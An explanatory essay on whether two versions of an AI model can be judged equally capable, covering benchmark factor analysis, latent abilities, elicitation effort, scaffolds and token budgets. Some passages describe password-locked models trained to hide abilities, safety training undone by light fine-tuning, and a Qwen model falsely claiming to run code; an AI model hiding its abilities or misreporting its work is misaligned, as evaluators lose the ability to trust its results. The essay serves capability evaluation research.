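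Running more benchmarks hardly improves the prediction. If A and B match exactly on twelve, the gap on the thirteenth has a standard deviation of about 13.2 points. Hundreds more benchmarks would determine the factor almost exactly, but would lower the standard deviation only to 12.6. For it to fall to 3 points, the factor would have to explain almost 99% of the variance.

### How much one factor explains

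Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of benchmarks created since 2023. The first component captured about half the variance and looks like general capability, because its listed weights were all positive and fairly similar. Many models had not taken many of the benchmarks, so Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates from similar models, which may have affected the result.

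The second component was much smaller, and only borderline distinguishable from what random data would produce. Models that score high on it are good at long tasks with a computer and tools, but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness".

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found a larger share, 79.4%, very close to that in the worked example. Zhu used Artificial Analysis's scores on twelve benchmarks for 96 model configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting.

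These shares depend heavily on which models are in the table. In the worked example, the factor contributes 320 to the variance and the residuals 80. Dropping the weakest and strongest models until the factor's standard deviation halves would cut its contribution to 80 and its share from 80% to 50%. The residuals would not change, so two models with equal factor scores would still differ by 12.6 points. A high share may therefore just mean that the table includes some very old models. Zhu found that release date alone accounted for about half the variation in the leading factor. Removing the date trend cut that factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. A and B usually come out within months of each other, so their release dates do not help distinguish them.

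### Fine-tuning every model before the test

Some of the residuals may arise because one model has seen many examples of a task in training and another has seen few. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested this by giving every model the same preparation. They fine-tuned each of 61 models separately on the training examples of each of 24 benchmarks before testing it on that benchmark, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models.

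Without fine-tuning, the first component explained 70% of the variance. With fine-tuning, it explained 86%, and 93% among the Qwen models alone, so one number per model nearly reproduced the table. The benchmarks also ranked the models more similarly, with the average Kendall's τ, which measures agreement between two rankings, rising from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks put a given pair of models in the same order 88% of the time instead of 76%. NQ-Open, a question-answering benchmark, had looked like an outlier, but its average τ against the others rose from 0.23 to 0.74 after fine-tuning.

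*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a way to adapt models without any training data. The adaptation also made the rankings on two mathematics benchmarks agree, which makes it more likely that unfamiliarity with the task caused much of the disagreement.

This result gives some support to a claim of equal abilities, which includes what a model can do after fine-tuning. The first component rose with the amount of computation used in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. If B is A with some further training, the two share that stage, so they should respond about equally well to the same fine-tuning. However, the largest model had only 14 billion parameters, most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice, and the very weak smallest models probably inflated the share. The result is also weak evidence about B as released, because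 users who don't fine-tune it get the uneven preparation too.

The table below shows the worked example's calculation for each of these shares. The standard deviation is assumed to be 20 points throughout, so the last column is only a rough comparison.

| Source | Scores | Share of first component | Standard deviation of the gap between two matched models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks since 2023 | about 50% | 20.0 points |
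| Zhang and colleagues | 61 models, as released | 70% | 15.5 points |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 79% | 12.8 points |
| Zhang and colleagues | 61 models, after fine-tuning | 86% | 10.6 points |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen models, after fine-tuning | 93% | 7.5 points |

### Predicting scores that were held back

A more direct check is to hide some scores and try to predict them. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, did this for 4,395 open models and 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles. An ordinary factor analysis gave one dominant factor that accounts for 72% of the variance the subtasks share. This factor correlated with the number of parameters, and Kearns argues that it is mostly a stand-in for model size. If so, a match between A and B on this factor may show little more than that they are the same size.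 But after Kearns removed the effect of size, the average correlation between subtasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48, so size does not explain all of it.

Kearns then built a statistical model in which a language model's size influences several factors. He held out each subtask in turn and estimated the factors from the other eighteen. He used the lowest-scoring 80% of language models to learn how scores on the held-out subtask depended on the factors, then predicted the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error, on a transformed scale, was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for a method based on principal components and 3.561 for one that used size alone. The difference between the first two could easily be chance (p = 0.637), but both did far better than size alone.

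The errors behind these averages vary widely. The error was 0.082 for questions about a small table of penguins and 5.879, about 70 times as large, for working out when a person was free during the day. Scores on the penguin questions correlate at 0.93 with scores on another subtask in the collection, about coloured objects.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, predicted missing benchmark scores from known ones, using 84 recent models and 133 benchmarks with only 23% of the scores known. Their method worked best with two factors, and half of its predictions for hidden scores were within 4.6 points. If it predicts the same score for two models and its errors for them are independent, their actual scores would typically differ by 6 or 7 points. Some errors were much larger, and the method could not reliably predict the scores of a model whose pattern of scores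 was unlike any other's.

They also predicted the scores of 27 models using only data from before each model's release. The median error was 9.2 points when one of a model's scores was known and 4.83 points when five were. These figures include the known scores as perfect predictions, so the error on the hidden scores alone must have been somewhat larger.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that scores on a benchmark are easier to predict when another benchmark correlates closely with it. Their predictions got worse when they hid every benchmark that correlated at 0.85 or more with the one they were predicting. An ability that nobody has tested may well not correlate that closely with any existing benchmark.

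### Why versions of one model may differ less

The standard deviation of 12.6 points applies when A and B share nothing but their factor score. If B is A with further training, it probably inherits many of A's particular strengths and weaknesses. If the correlation between their residuals is r, the variance of the gap is 160 × (1 − r), so the standard deviation falls to 6.3 points at r = 0.75 and 4.0 at r = 0.9.

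Epoch AI's second component suggests that residuals persist, since the five models that scored highest on it ranged from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Claude Opus 4. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that their predictions for a model got worse when they hid the models with the most similar scores. Hiding the other models from the same developer had no clear effect, so a shared developer may matter less than expected. A developer can measure r by checking how far apart earlier pairs of its model versions were on benchmarks it added later.

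The inherited residuals are probably least reliable in the area the developer was trying to improve. They can also change elsewhere, as when GPT-6 Astra improved overall but did worse on DeepSWE.

### What the prediction takes for granted

To conclude that B matches A on an untested ability, the developer has to make three assumptions, each open to doubt: that the existing benchmarks are a fair sample of abilities, that the untested ability follows the common factor, and that B's training did not change it independently of that factor.

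People tend to choose similar benchmarks, which can also produce one dominant factor. Ten arithmetic exams would produce one, but it wouldn't help predict ability at poetry. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten popular benchmarks, and took this partly as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that developers also train their models to do well on known benchmarks, whereas nobody trains people to do well on the tests psychologists give them.

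The relationship between scores on different tests depends on who takes them. Most people find abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI easy and do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) combined scores from people and models in one table and needed four factors to describe them. These roughly correspond to puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks, and older question-answering tests. Four factors predicted left-out scores much better than one did, but only 6% of the table was filled, and the result was stable only after the analysts added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as ordinary people at everything.

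The evidence on dangerous abilities is mixed. In that four-factor analysis, tests of weapons-related chemistry and biology fell on the same factor as ordinary science questions. This helps the developer, because a match on harmless science tests is then some evidence of a match in dangerous knowledge. But factual knowledge is only part of the ability to do harm.

Tendencies fit the pattern much less well. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 134 models. One factor explained only 47% of the variance, and the paper settled on three. How strictly a model refuses requests was almost unrelated to the factor behind TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, and Do-Not-Answer, a set of requests that models should decline. An unusual ability may not follow any factor. No benchmark score would have predicted the French-speaking Qwen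 model, and users have found abilities after release that benchmarks did not predict.

Whether training can change one ability without changing the others depends on why the common factor exists. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines performance on all tasks, so developers can only improve them all together. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate, but developers work on each one because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. If the contingent world is the real one, two models that match on forty benchmarks show only that their developers put similar work into those forty, and how they compare on another benchmark may depend on whether each developer worked on that ability too.

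Epoch AI took Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Krakauer found that one factor explained 92% of the variance on four benchmarks in 2023 and early 2024, but 64% after reasoning models arrived. This would also fit the contingent world, but the later figure rests on only four models. The fine-tuning experiment is mixed evidence. A single factor explained nearly all of the variation in its scores, which looks like a deep ability, but the rankings changed so much because training on one task can raise the score on that task specifically.

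The truth is probably somewhere in between, and B's developer knows more than outsiders about where. If B's extra training was on accounting software, its accounting skills need direct tests, but its chemistry skills can be predicted from A's more safely. Even that prediction could be wrong, because training can have effects that nobody intended, as in the Qwen3.5-9B experiment.

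## What a latent capability is

Forecasts based on other benchmarks cover only what model B would do under a benchmark's usual conditions, typically one prompt, one attempt and no extra training. Users can change all of these, and the effect on scores can be very large. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1 8B scored 84.9% on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. *Reachability Is Not Realization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 13.3% for the same model on the same benchmark. The two papers used different samples of questions, but that can't explain a gap of more than 70 points. The set-up in the second paper probably left the model little room to write out its working. Capability always means what a model can do under stated conditions, so a developer comparing A and B has to decide which conditions count.

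### Success if the model tries

Philosophers have often held that a person can do something, such as swim, if she would do it were she to try. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapted this conditional to language models. Because it is unclear whether a model can try to do anything, they replaced trying with the condition that the best explanation of the model's output is that it is directed at the task. On their definition, a model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions, its outputs directed at the task reliably succeed. Background conditions include the prompt, the sampling method and the software around the model.

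Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model replies 57, which is correct but no evidence that it can add. A tester can check whether the model is trying to add by changing 23 to 24, which should change the answer, and by rewording the question, which should not. Under Harding and Sharadin's procedure, the tester discards outputs that fail this check and measures how often the rest succeed. The tester has to choose the check in advance, or they could dismiss every failure as a case of not trying. The check doesn't suit tasks such as translation, where almost any change to the input changes the right answer.

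Under this definition, a model may have an ability that any number of prompts fail to elicit, and one good prompt can establish it. A fair comparison therefore uses the best conditions for each model, which may differ. This matters for A and B because the developer has probably spent months refining prompts for A. Li and colleagues looked at GSM8K questions that a model could answer only some of the time and didn't answer by default. After further training, the new model answered 46.4% of them with its own prompt format, but only 19.2% with the original model's format.

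The best-known objection to the conditional is that someone may be unable to try. A person with a severe phobia of spiders would pick one up if she tried, but she can't bring herself to try, so it seems wrong to say that she can do it. Roderick Chisholm and Keith Lehrer raised this kind of problem in the 1960s. Harding and Sharadin consider a hypothetical model whose safety training works perfectly, so that no prompt ever makes it attempt hate speech. The model might succeed if it tried, but most people would say that the training had removed the ability. We could repair the conditional by also requiring that the model be likely to take some action that would normally accomplish the task.

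For A and B, it is simpler to state the conditions under which each shows a capability. The perfectly trained model cannot produce hate speech under any prompt, but it might after a little fine-tuning, which matters if someone steals its parameters. Harding and Sharadin argue that the safety training of real models mostly changes how often they attempt harmful tasks and has little effect on how often those attempts succeed. Light fine-tuning easily undoes this training.

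Something outside the model can also block an ability. A model behind a perfect content filter still has the blocked ability in general, but not as released, much as a vase in thick bubble wrap is still fragile. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are one model with different safeguards, so they have the same general abilities.

### Why a model may not show an ability

An ability can be missing from test results for several reasons, and each calls for a different response from the tester.

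| The ability is | What ordinary testing shows | What would bring it out |
|---|---|---|
| Untested | Nothing, because no item calls for it | A new item |
| Unreliable | Success on some attempts and failure on others | More attempts |
| Withheld | Refusals, or failures that someone has trained into the model | Removing the restriction |
| Latent | Failure | A better prompt, a scaffold or light fine-tuning |
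| Absent | Failure | Only teaching the model the skill |

These categories overlap. Repeated attempts are a form of elicitation, so an unreliable ability is latent for a tester who makes only one attempt. A withheld ability is a latent ability that someone has hidden on purpose. For example, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt and Roger, 2024) fine-tuned models to hide some of their abilities unless the prompt contained a password.

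Latent and absent abilities are the hardest to tell apart because both can produce the same failures. Li and colleagues therefore describe an answer that a limited search fails to find as unobserved rather than impossible for the model. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by a model's probability of success. Tasks with a probability near zero are beyond the model, tasks above a chosen threshold are ones it can do reliably, and the rest are at the frontier of what it is learning. With only a hundred attempts, though, a tester can't tell a very small probability from zero.

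### Performance against effort

If ability depends on conditions, a test score is one point on a curve of performance against elicitation effort. Effort could mean hours spent on prompts, the quality of the scaffold, the number of fine-tuning examples, or the number of attempts, which is the easiest to work with.

Suppose models A and B both pass 30% of tasks in one attempt. A always solves the same 30% and never the rest. B has a 30% chance of solving any task, independently on each attempt. The table shows the share of tasks that each solves at least once.

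| Attempts per task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 30% | 51% |
| 3 | 30% | 66% |
| 5 | 30% | 83% |
| 10 | 30% | 97% |

B fails a task ten times in a row with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. A developer who gave each model one attempt per task would call them equivalent, but a user who gave each model ten would find that B solved more than three times as many tasks. Running the suite twice would show the difference, because B's results would change on about 42% of the tasks while A's would stay the same.

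B's advantage depends on someone being able to recognise a correct answer, for instance by running the code it writes. Otherwise, the user could pick the most common of the ten answers, which works well if B's wrong answers all differ. But if B always makes the same mistake, the correct answer will be the most common only about 10% of the time, counting half of the ties as successes.

Li and colleagues measured this gap in real models. They call a question *realized* if the model answers it correctly under its default procedure, and *reachable* if a specified search, such as eight samples, finds the correct answer at least once. On 150 GSM8K questions, the results for two models were:

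| Model | Default answer | Most common of 8 | At least one of 8 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 13.3% | 18.7% | 44.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 32.7% | 32.7% | 35.3% |

Llama was 19 points behind on the default answer but 9 points ahead with eight samples and a perfect checker. With only 150 questions, the 9-point lead could be partly luck, but the 28-point swing is unlikely to be. Without the checker, Llama stayed well behind.

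Further training can have the same effect on successive versions. Li and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 32B with DAPO-32B, the same model after reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. On 300 maths questions, the default score rose from 55.0% to 69.7%, but the share of questions answered correctly at least once in 200 samples fell from 96.0% to 82.7%. The trained model is therefore better for a user who wants a single answer, while the original is better for a user who can check 200. Even the weaker claim that the trained model can do no more than the original is false when each gives one answer, though on these questions it is true when each gives 200.

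A search with many samples may also count lucky guesses as reachable answers. If a model answers a question correctly 1% of the time, there is an 87% chance that at least one of 200 samples will be correct. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that guessed at random would reach 90% of the answers in eight attempts. A reachable score is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts and the chance of guessing correctly.

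### Strict, average and any-phrasing accuracy

Users also vary the wording, often without meaning to. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih and colleagues reworded questions from four benchmarks, much as in their study of accessibility, and gave them to 13 models. Strict accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly in every wording, average accuracy is the mean over all wordings, and any-phrasing accuracy is the share it answers correctly in at least one wording. Faghih and colleagues treat any-phrasing accuracy as an approximate upper limit on what the model knows.

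Average accuracy was usually within 5 points of the score on the original wording. Strict accuracy was much lower and any-phrasing accuracy much higher, in some cases by about 30 points. One option is to call an ability reliable if it passes the strict test, and latent if it passes only the any-phrasing test. This classification depends on how many wordings the tester tries, because each added wording can only lower the strict score and raise the any-phrasing score. Two models' scores are therefore comparable only if both were tested on the same wordings.

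Faghih and colleagues also tried to make some of this latent knowledge usable by having models reword each question before answering it. On a test of short factual questions, six of seven models gave more correct answers, but the gains were small. GPT-4.1 rose from 39.4% to 41.8% with almost no increase in wrong answers. GPT-3.5 rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it declined to answer far less often. This probably makes GPT-3.5 worse for a user who can't check its answers.

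### Revealing an ability or teaching one

An ability that appears after fine-tuning may be new, because fine-tuning changes the model. Harding and Sharadin treat the fine-tuned version as a different model, but they take very light training, measured in computation, as indirect evidence that the original already had the ability.

In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) proposed measuring how much information the model absorbs from the examples. The length of a correct answer, in bits, is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave it. An answer with probability ½ has a length of 1 bit, and an answer with probability 1 has a length of 0 bits. The tester adds up the lengths of the training answers, measuring each one just before the model trains on it, and then subtracts the total length of the same number of new answers under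 the finished model. The difference is the excess description length.

For example, suppose A and B both answer a type of yes-or-no question at chance, and both answer it perfectly after training on 1,000 examples. B is perfect after the first example, so it has absorbed 1 bit. A improves steadily, with its loss per answer falling linearly from 1 bit to zero, so it has absorbed about 500 bits. The models have the same scores before and after training, but A had to learn an ability that was already latent in B.

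One example can be enough because it may show the model which of several possible responses the tester wants. Donoway and colleagues point out that "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all correct responses to "What is 2 + 2?". A single example shows which one to give without teaching any arithmetic. Fine-tuning also teaches the required answer format quickly, which can look like a sudden gain in skill, so Donoway and colleagues recommend measuring only the part of the output that contains the answer. The result depends on the training procedure, so the developer must use the same one for A and B. The theory's worked cases are deliberately simplified.

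Another approach is to train very few parameters, as in the experiment that brought out Qwen's false claims about running code. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, compared pre-trained models with their fully fine-tuned versions. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to 50% of the difference in performance. Recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters.

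If each parameter takes 16 bits, 100 parameters hold 200 bytes, about two lines of text. A complex new skill seems unlikely to fit in that space, so the model almost certainly already had the ability behind this part of the gain. Ten thousand parameters hold 20,000 bytes, or several pages of text, which could contain substantial new instruction. A logistic curve, which is S-shaped, fits the relationship between the number of parameters and the performance recovered. The curve has no sudden break, so any cut-off between revealing an existing skill and teaching a new one is a matter of choice.

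A control model can make that choice less arbitrary. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* applies the same restricted training to control models of similar size that probably lack the behaviour. A developer could use A as the control for B. If training 1,000 parameters brings out a skill in B but not in A, B's extra training probably added the skill, or at least made it easier to bring out.

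The developer can also check whether the model occasionally gave the right answers before training. In four comparisons by Li and colleagues, reinforcement learning led models to answer between 11 and 68 new questions correctly by default. The original model had already reached the right answer to every one of them within 200 samples, which suggests that this training mostly made existing abilities more reliable. Questions that the original model got right in more than 35% of samples were the most likely to improve. Other training changed the share of questions that a model could reach. In a family of OLMo models, reinforcement learning on maths alone lowered this share from 74.0% to 60.7%, while the share for a version trained on example answers was 82.0%.

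Li and colleagues found that removing part of a network can also bring out an ability. They studied questions where a model gave the correct option a higher probability than the others but wrote a wrong answer when asked directly. In six cases, switching off one block of the network fixed 68–92% of these failures and broke at most 12% of a separate set of answers that the model had got right. Choosing one block out of 64 takes only 6 bits of information, so the choice can hardly have taught the model the answers. Such failures occurred in only 27 of 284 combinations of model and task.

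A developer comparing A and B often does not need to decide whether fine-tuning reveals a skill or teaches it. If the same small amount of fine-tuning gives both models the same skill, they are equivalent in that respect for a user who can fine-tune them. The distinction matters more for predicting how hard an ability will be for someone else to obtain. A latent ability may need only a few examples to bring out, while a skill that the model has to learn may need thousands. If those examples are hard to get, as with instructions for making a weapon, a model that needs only a few is much more dangerous, even if both models fail every ordinary test in the same way.

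## How much elicitation effort is enough

Nobody can try every way of bringing out an ability, so a developer comparing models A and B has to stop at some point. The developer might then argue that the search was hard enough to show that the models are equivalent. That argument has three premises:

1. The testers spent the same effort on A and on B.
2. Their methods suited both models equally well.
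3. No method that they left out would bring out more in B than in A.

Testers can check the first two by experiment. The third concerns methods that nobody used, so it needs other support. It is less demanding than it looks, because it allows both models to have undiscovered abilities as long as they are the same ones, and it only has to cover methods within a realistic user's means.

### Equal budgets

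Testers usually measure effort in tokens, counting everything the AI model reads and writes during one attempt. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models up to 50 million tokens per attempt at a set of hacking exercises. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that the models solved about 8% of the exercises only after the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. The success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled, and newer models made better use of the extra tokens than older ones.

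As with repeated attempts, two models can therefore score the same with a small token budget and differently with a large one. Suppose A and B both solve 5% of the exercises with 2 million tokens, and each doubling of the budget adds 1 percentage point for A and 5 for B. At 50 million tokens, A solves about 10% and B about 28%.

A small budget also cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task grew roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. Agents used millions of tokens for each hour of human work. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated that, with 2.5 million tokens, the leading models could complete hacking tasks that take a person about 2 hours 80% of the time. With 50 million tokens, they could do the same for tasks of about 14 hours.

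Outside hacking, the effect varies widely. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, with much larger budgets than testers normally allow. The models could submit answers repeatedly and summarised their earlier work when it no longer fitted in their context.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
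|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gain on FrontierMath had a spread of 11 points across models, nearly as large as the gain itself. The two oldest models stopped improving at smaller budgets there, while the newer ones generally kept improving. A developer therefore can't assume that A and the newer model, B, would gain equally.

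Two setups can also use the same number of tokens but give the model different amounts of help. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised the score by 25.2 points when the model got feedback on whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when it did not. The larger gain is realistic only for users who can check the answers themselves.

Extra tokens seem to matter less in the software tasks used by METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. According to *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), raising the budget of Claude Opus 4.5 from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the length of the tasks it could complete. METR also gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million.

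### Scaffolds that suit one model better

The easiest way to test model B is to reuse the prompts and scaffolds that the developer has refined for model A. Suppose A scores 70% in its own scaffold, which is the best it can do. B also scores 70% there, but would score 80% in a scaffold designed for it. The models tie even though B can score 10 points higher. This error makes B look safer than it is when the developer is claiming that B is no more dangerous than A, but it is conservative when the claim is that B is at least as useful.

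The size of this bias depends on how differently models respond to the same scaffold. In the single-author preprint *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of tasks that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In the first scaffold, the model acts, sees the result and acts again in a simple loop. In the second, it plays a planner, an actor and a rater who checks the work. In the third, it writes a plan and then carries it out.

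On the harder tasks, changing the scaffold moved Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 points, with the simple loop doing worst, and GPT-5.5's by only 6 points. Among Anthropic's models, the strongest gained most from the structured scaffolds on these tasks, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. The 28-point figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. The simple loop also had somewhat different tools from the other scaffolds, so the scaffold's design may not explain the whole gap.

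Other comparisons have found smaller effects. METR tested Opus 4.5 with Claude Code and GPT-5 with Codex, the scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models, and neither clearly beat METR's general-purpose scaffolds. METR's preliminary results suggested, though, that Opus 4.5 does better with a simple loop and GPT-5 with a scaffold that proposes several actions and picks the best. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that changing the scaffold changed the same model's pass rate by 0 to 8 points, but the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Under a tight token budget, a model in a wasteful scaffold would run out first, which could make the difference in pass rates much larger.

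A developer can reduce the bias by running both models in A's scaffold and in one adjusted to B, then comparing each model's best result. The developer has to put about as much work into adjusting the scaffold to B as went into adjusting it to A, or the comparison still favours A.

### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, and it scores players on how few actions they need compared with people. On the same day in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% in its Provider Adapter harness, according to the organisation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

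The two harnesses differ in what information the model retains. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and summarises long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for its models.

ARC Prize ran both harnesses with six settings for how much the model reasons.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
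|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The better run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000, so spending the same amount on two models doesn't mean they had equally good conditions.

The table also shows that strong elicitation can make a test so easy that it no longer distinguishes between settings. The six settings are up to 45 points apart in the Standard harness. In the Provider Adapter, the better harness, they all score close to 100% and within 3.2 points of one another, so a tester with a 5-point margin would call them equivalent. If A and B both score near the maximum after strong elicitation, the developer needs harder tasks before claiming anything about whether they are equal.

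An earlier OpenAI model had shown a similar effect. The ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when the company kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but it already uses these settings in its own products.

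The opposite mistake is to give only the new model the better harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledged that many reports, including TNW's own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where GPT-6 Astra got 62.7%. The improvement was still very large, but the mismatch exaggerated it by 37 points.

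ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses, using the Standard harness to compare models under one minimal set of conditions and the Provider Adapter to show how well a model does with features built for it. The elicitation argument requires both equal effort and suitable methods, and these can conflict. Results from identical conditions are easy to compare, but those conditions may suit one model better than another. If each model is tested under the conditions that suit it best, testers may not know whether a difference comes from the model or the software.

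### Methods that nobody tried

Testers can't observe what their methods missed, but they can measure how well those methods find abilities they know exist. Mutation testing similarly checks whether a test suite catches planted faults.

Greenblatt and Roger did this with the password-locked models from the previous section. The tasks included writing code, solving maths problems, answering multiple-choice questions and explaining faults in code. Most of the models had about 7 billion parameters, and without the password they performed like much weaker ones. The researchers then tried to recover the full ability without using the password.

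Where the answers were long, as in coding and maths, fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one recognisable type of problem also unlocked other types, and unlocking one ability could unlock others locked with a different password.

Recovery was less reliable when testers lacked good examples. Examples from a weaker model raised the tested model's performance above the weaker model's level, but not to the tested model's full level. If testers could recognise good answers but not write them, reinforcement learning often recovered most of the ability, as long as the starting examples were not too poor. The method is therefore weakest when a model can do something that its testers can neither demonstrate nor judge.

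Prompting recovers hidden abilities in some cases but not others. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) reports that Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) recovered them on multiple-choice questions with prompts alone. On a coding task, they had blocked one model's ability by a different kind of training, and only fine-tuning recovered it. A developer who had used only prompts would have concluded that this model could not do the task.

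These experiments make it more plausible that light fine-tuning would find an ability hidden in B. However, the researchers planted the abilities themselves, using small models and a limited range of tasks, and naturally hidden abilities may be harder to find. Fine-tuning also doesn't show what a model could do with better tools or scaffolding.

The developer's own knowledge can help testers elicit capabilities. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI told METR that it had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically, and that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities. METR had not independently verified these statements, and the first covers only techniques OpenAI already knew about. For a comparison between A and B, the developer can at least give its testers every tool its own engineers use.

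### When to stop

One rule is to stop when more effort no longer helps. McFadyen and colleagues treated a curve as levelling off if the last doubling of tokens raised the score by less than about 0.3 points, which is a rate of less than 1 point per tenfold increase. By this rule, all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models tested on AISI's hacking exercises were still improving at 50 million. On HealthBench, all six had levelled off within the usual budget.

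The rule depends a good deal on test size. FrontierMath had only 12 problems, with five attempts at each under each condition, so a single success adds 1.7 points. A curve therefore counts as flat only if no attempt succeeded during the last doubling. Even if all 60 attempts were independent, the true rate of such late successes could still be as high as 5% by the rule of three.

A curve can be flat for one kind of effort and not for another. On HealthBench, using 10 million tokens instead of 16,000 improved results very little. But when McFadyen and colleagues scored each attempt as a pass or a fail, letting models submit more than one answer raised the share of passes by 14 percentage points. A curve can also flatten because of a limit on steps or time rather than a limit of the model.

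It is unclear whether returns always flatten eventually. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, found that they did in every period of model releases it examined. However, in its first evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, AISI found that performance in simulated network attacks was still improving at 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues later found that a newer version of the model levelled off within 100 million tokens on one of these simulations, at a high but not perfect score.

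A fixed budget is simpler, makes scores comparable, and lets the developer state the claim exactly, for example "no difference found with up to 10 million tokens per attempt". But it gives no reason to think that the claim holds at 20 million.

Irregular, a security company that worked with AISI, proposed choosing the budget by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose an attempt with a small budget costs $3 and succeeds 10% of the time, so each success costs $30. With a medium budget, an attempt costs $6 and succeeds 30% of the time, so each success costs $20. With a large budget, an attempt costs $10 and succeeds 36% of the time, so each success costs about $28. The medium budget has the lowest cost per success, but testing with it misses any task that the model can complete only with a large budget, and someone who badly wants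 that task done will pay the extra.

Testers can instead try to match the effort of the people who might use or misuse the model, roughly as the European Commission's chapter asks. This is harder than matching their total spending, because testers spread their money over many tasks while a user can concentrate on one. AISI's attempts at 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average. At that price, five attempts at each of 71 exercises cost $3,550, or $50 per exercise. A user with $1,000 could make 100 attempts at a single exercise. If B succeeds in 2% of attempts at that exercise, the testers have about a 10% chance of seeing a success, and the user has an 87% chance.

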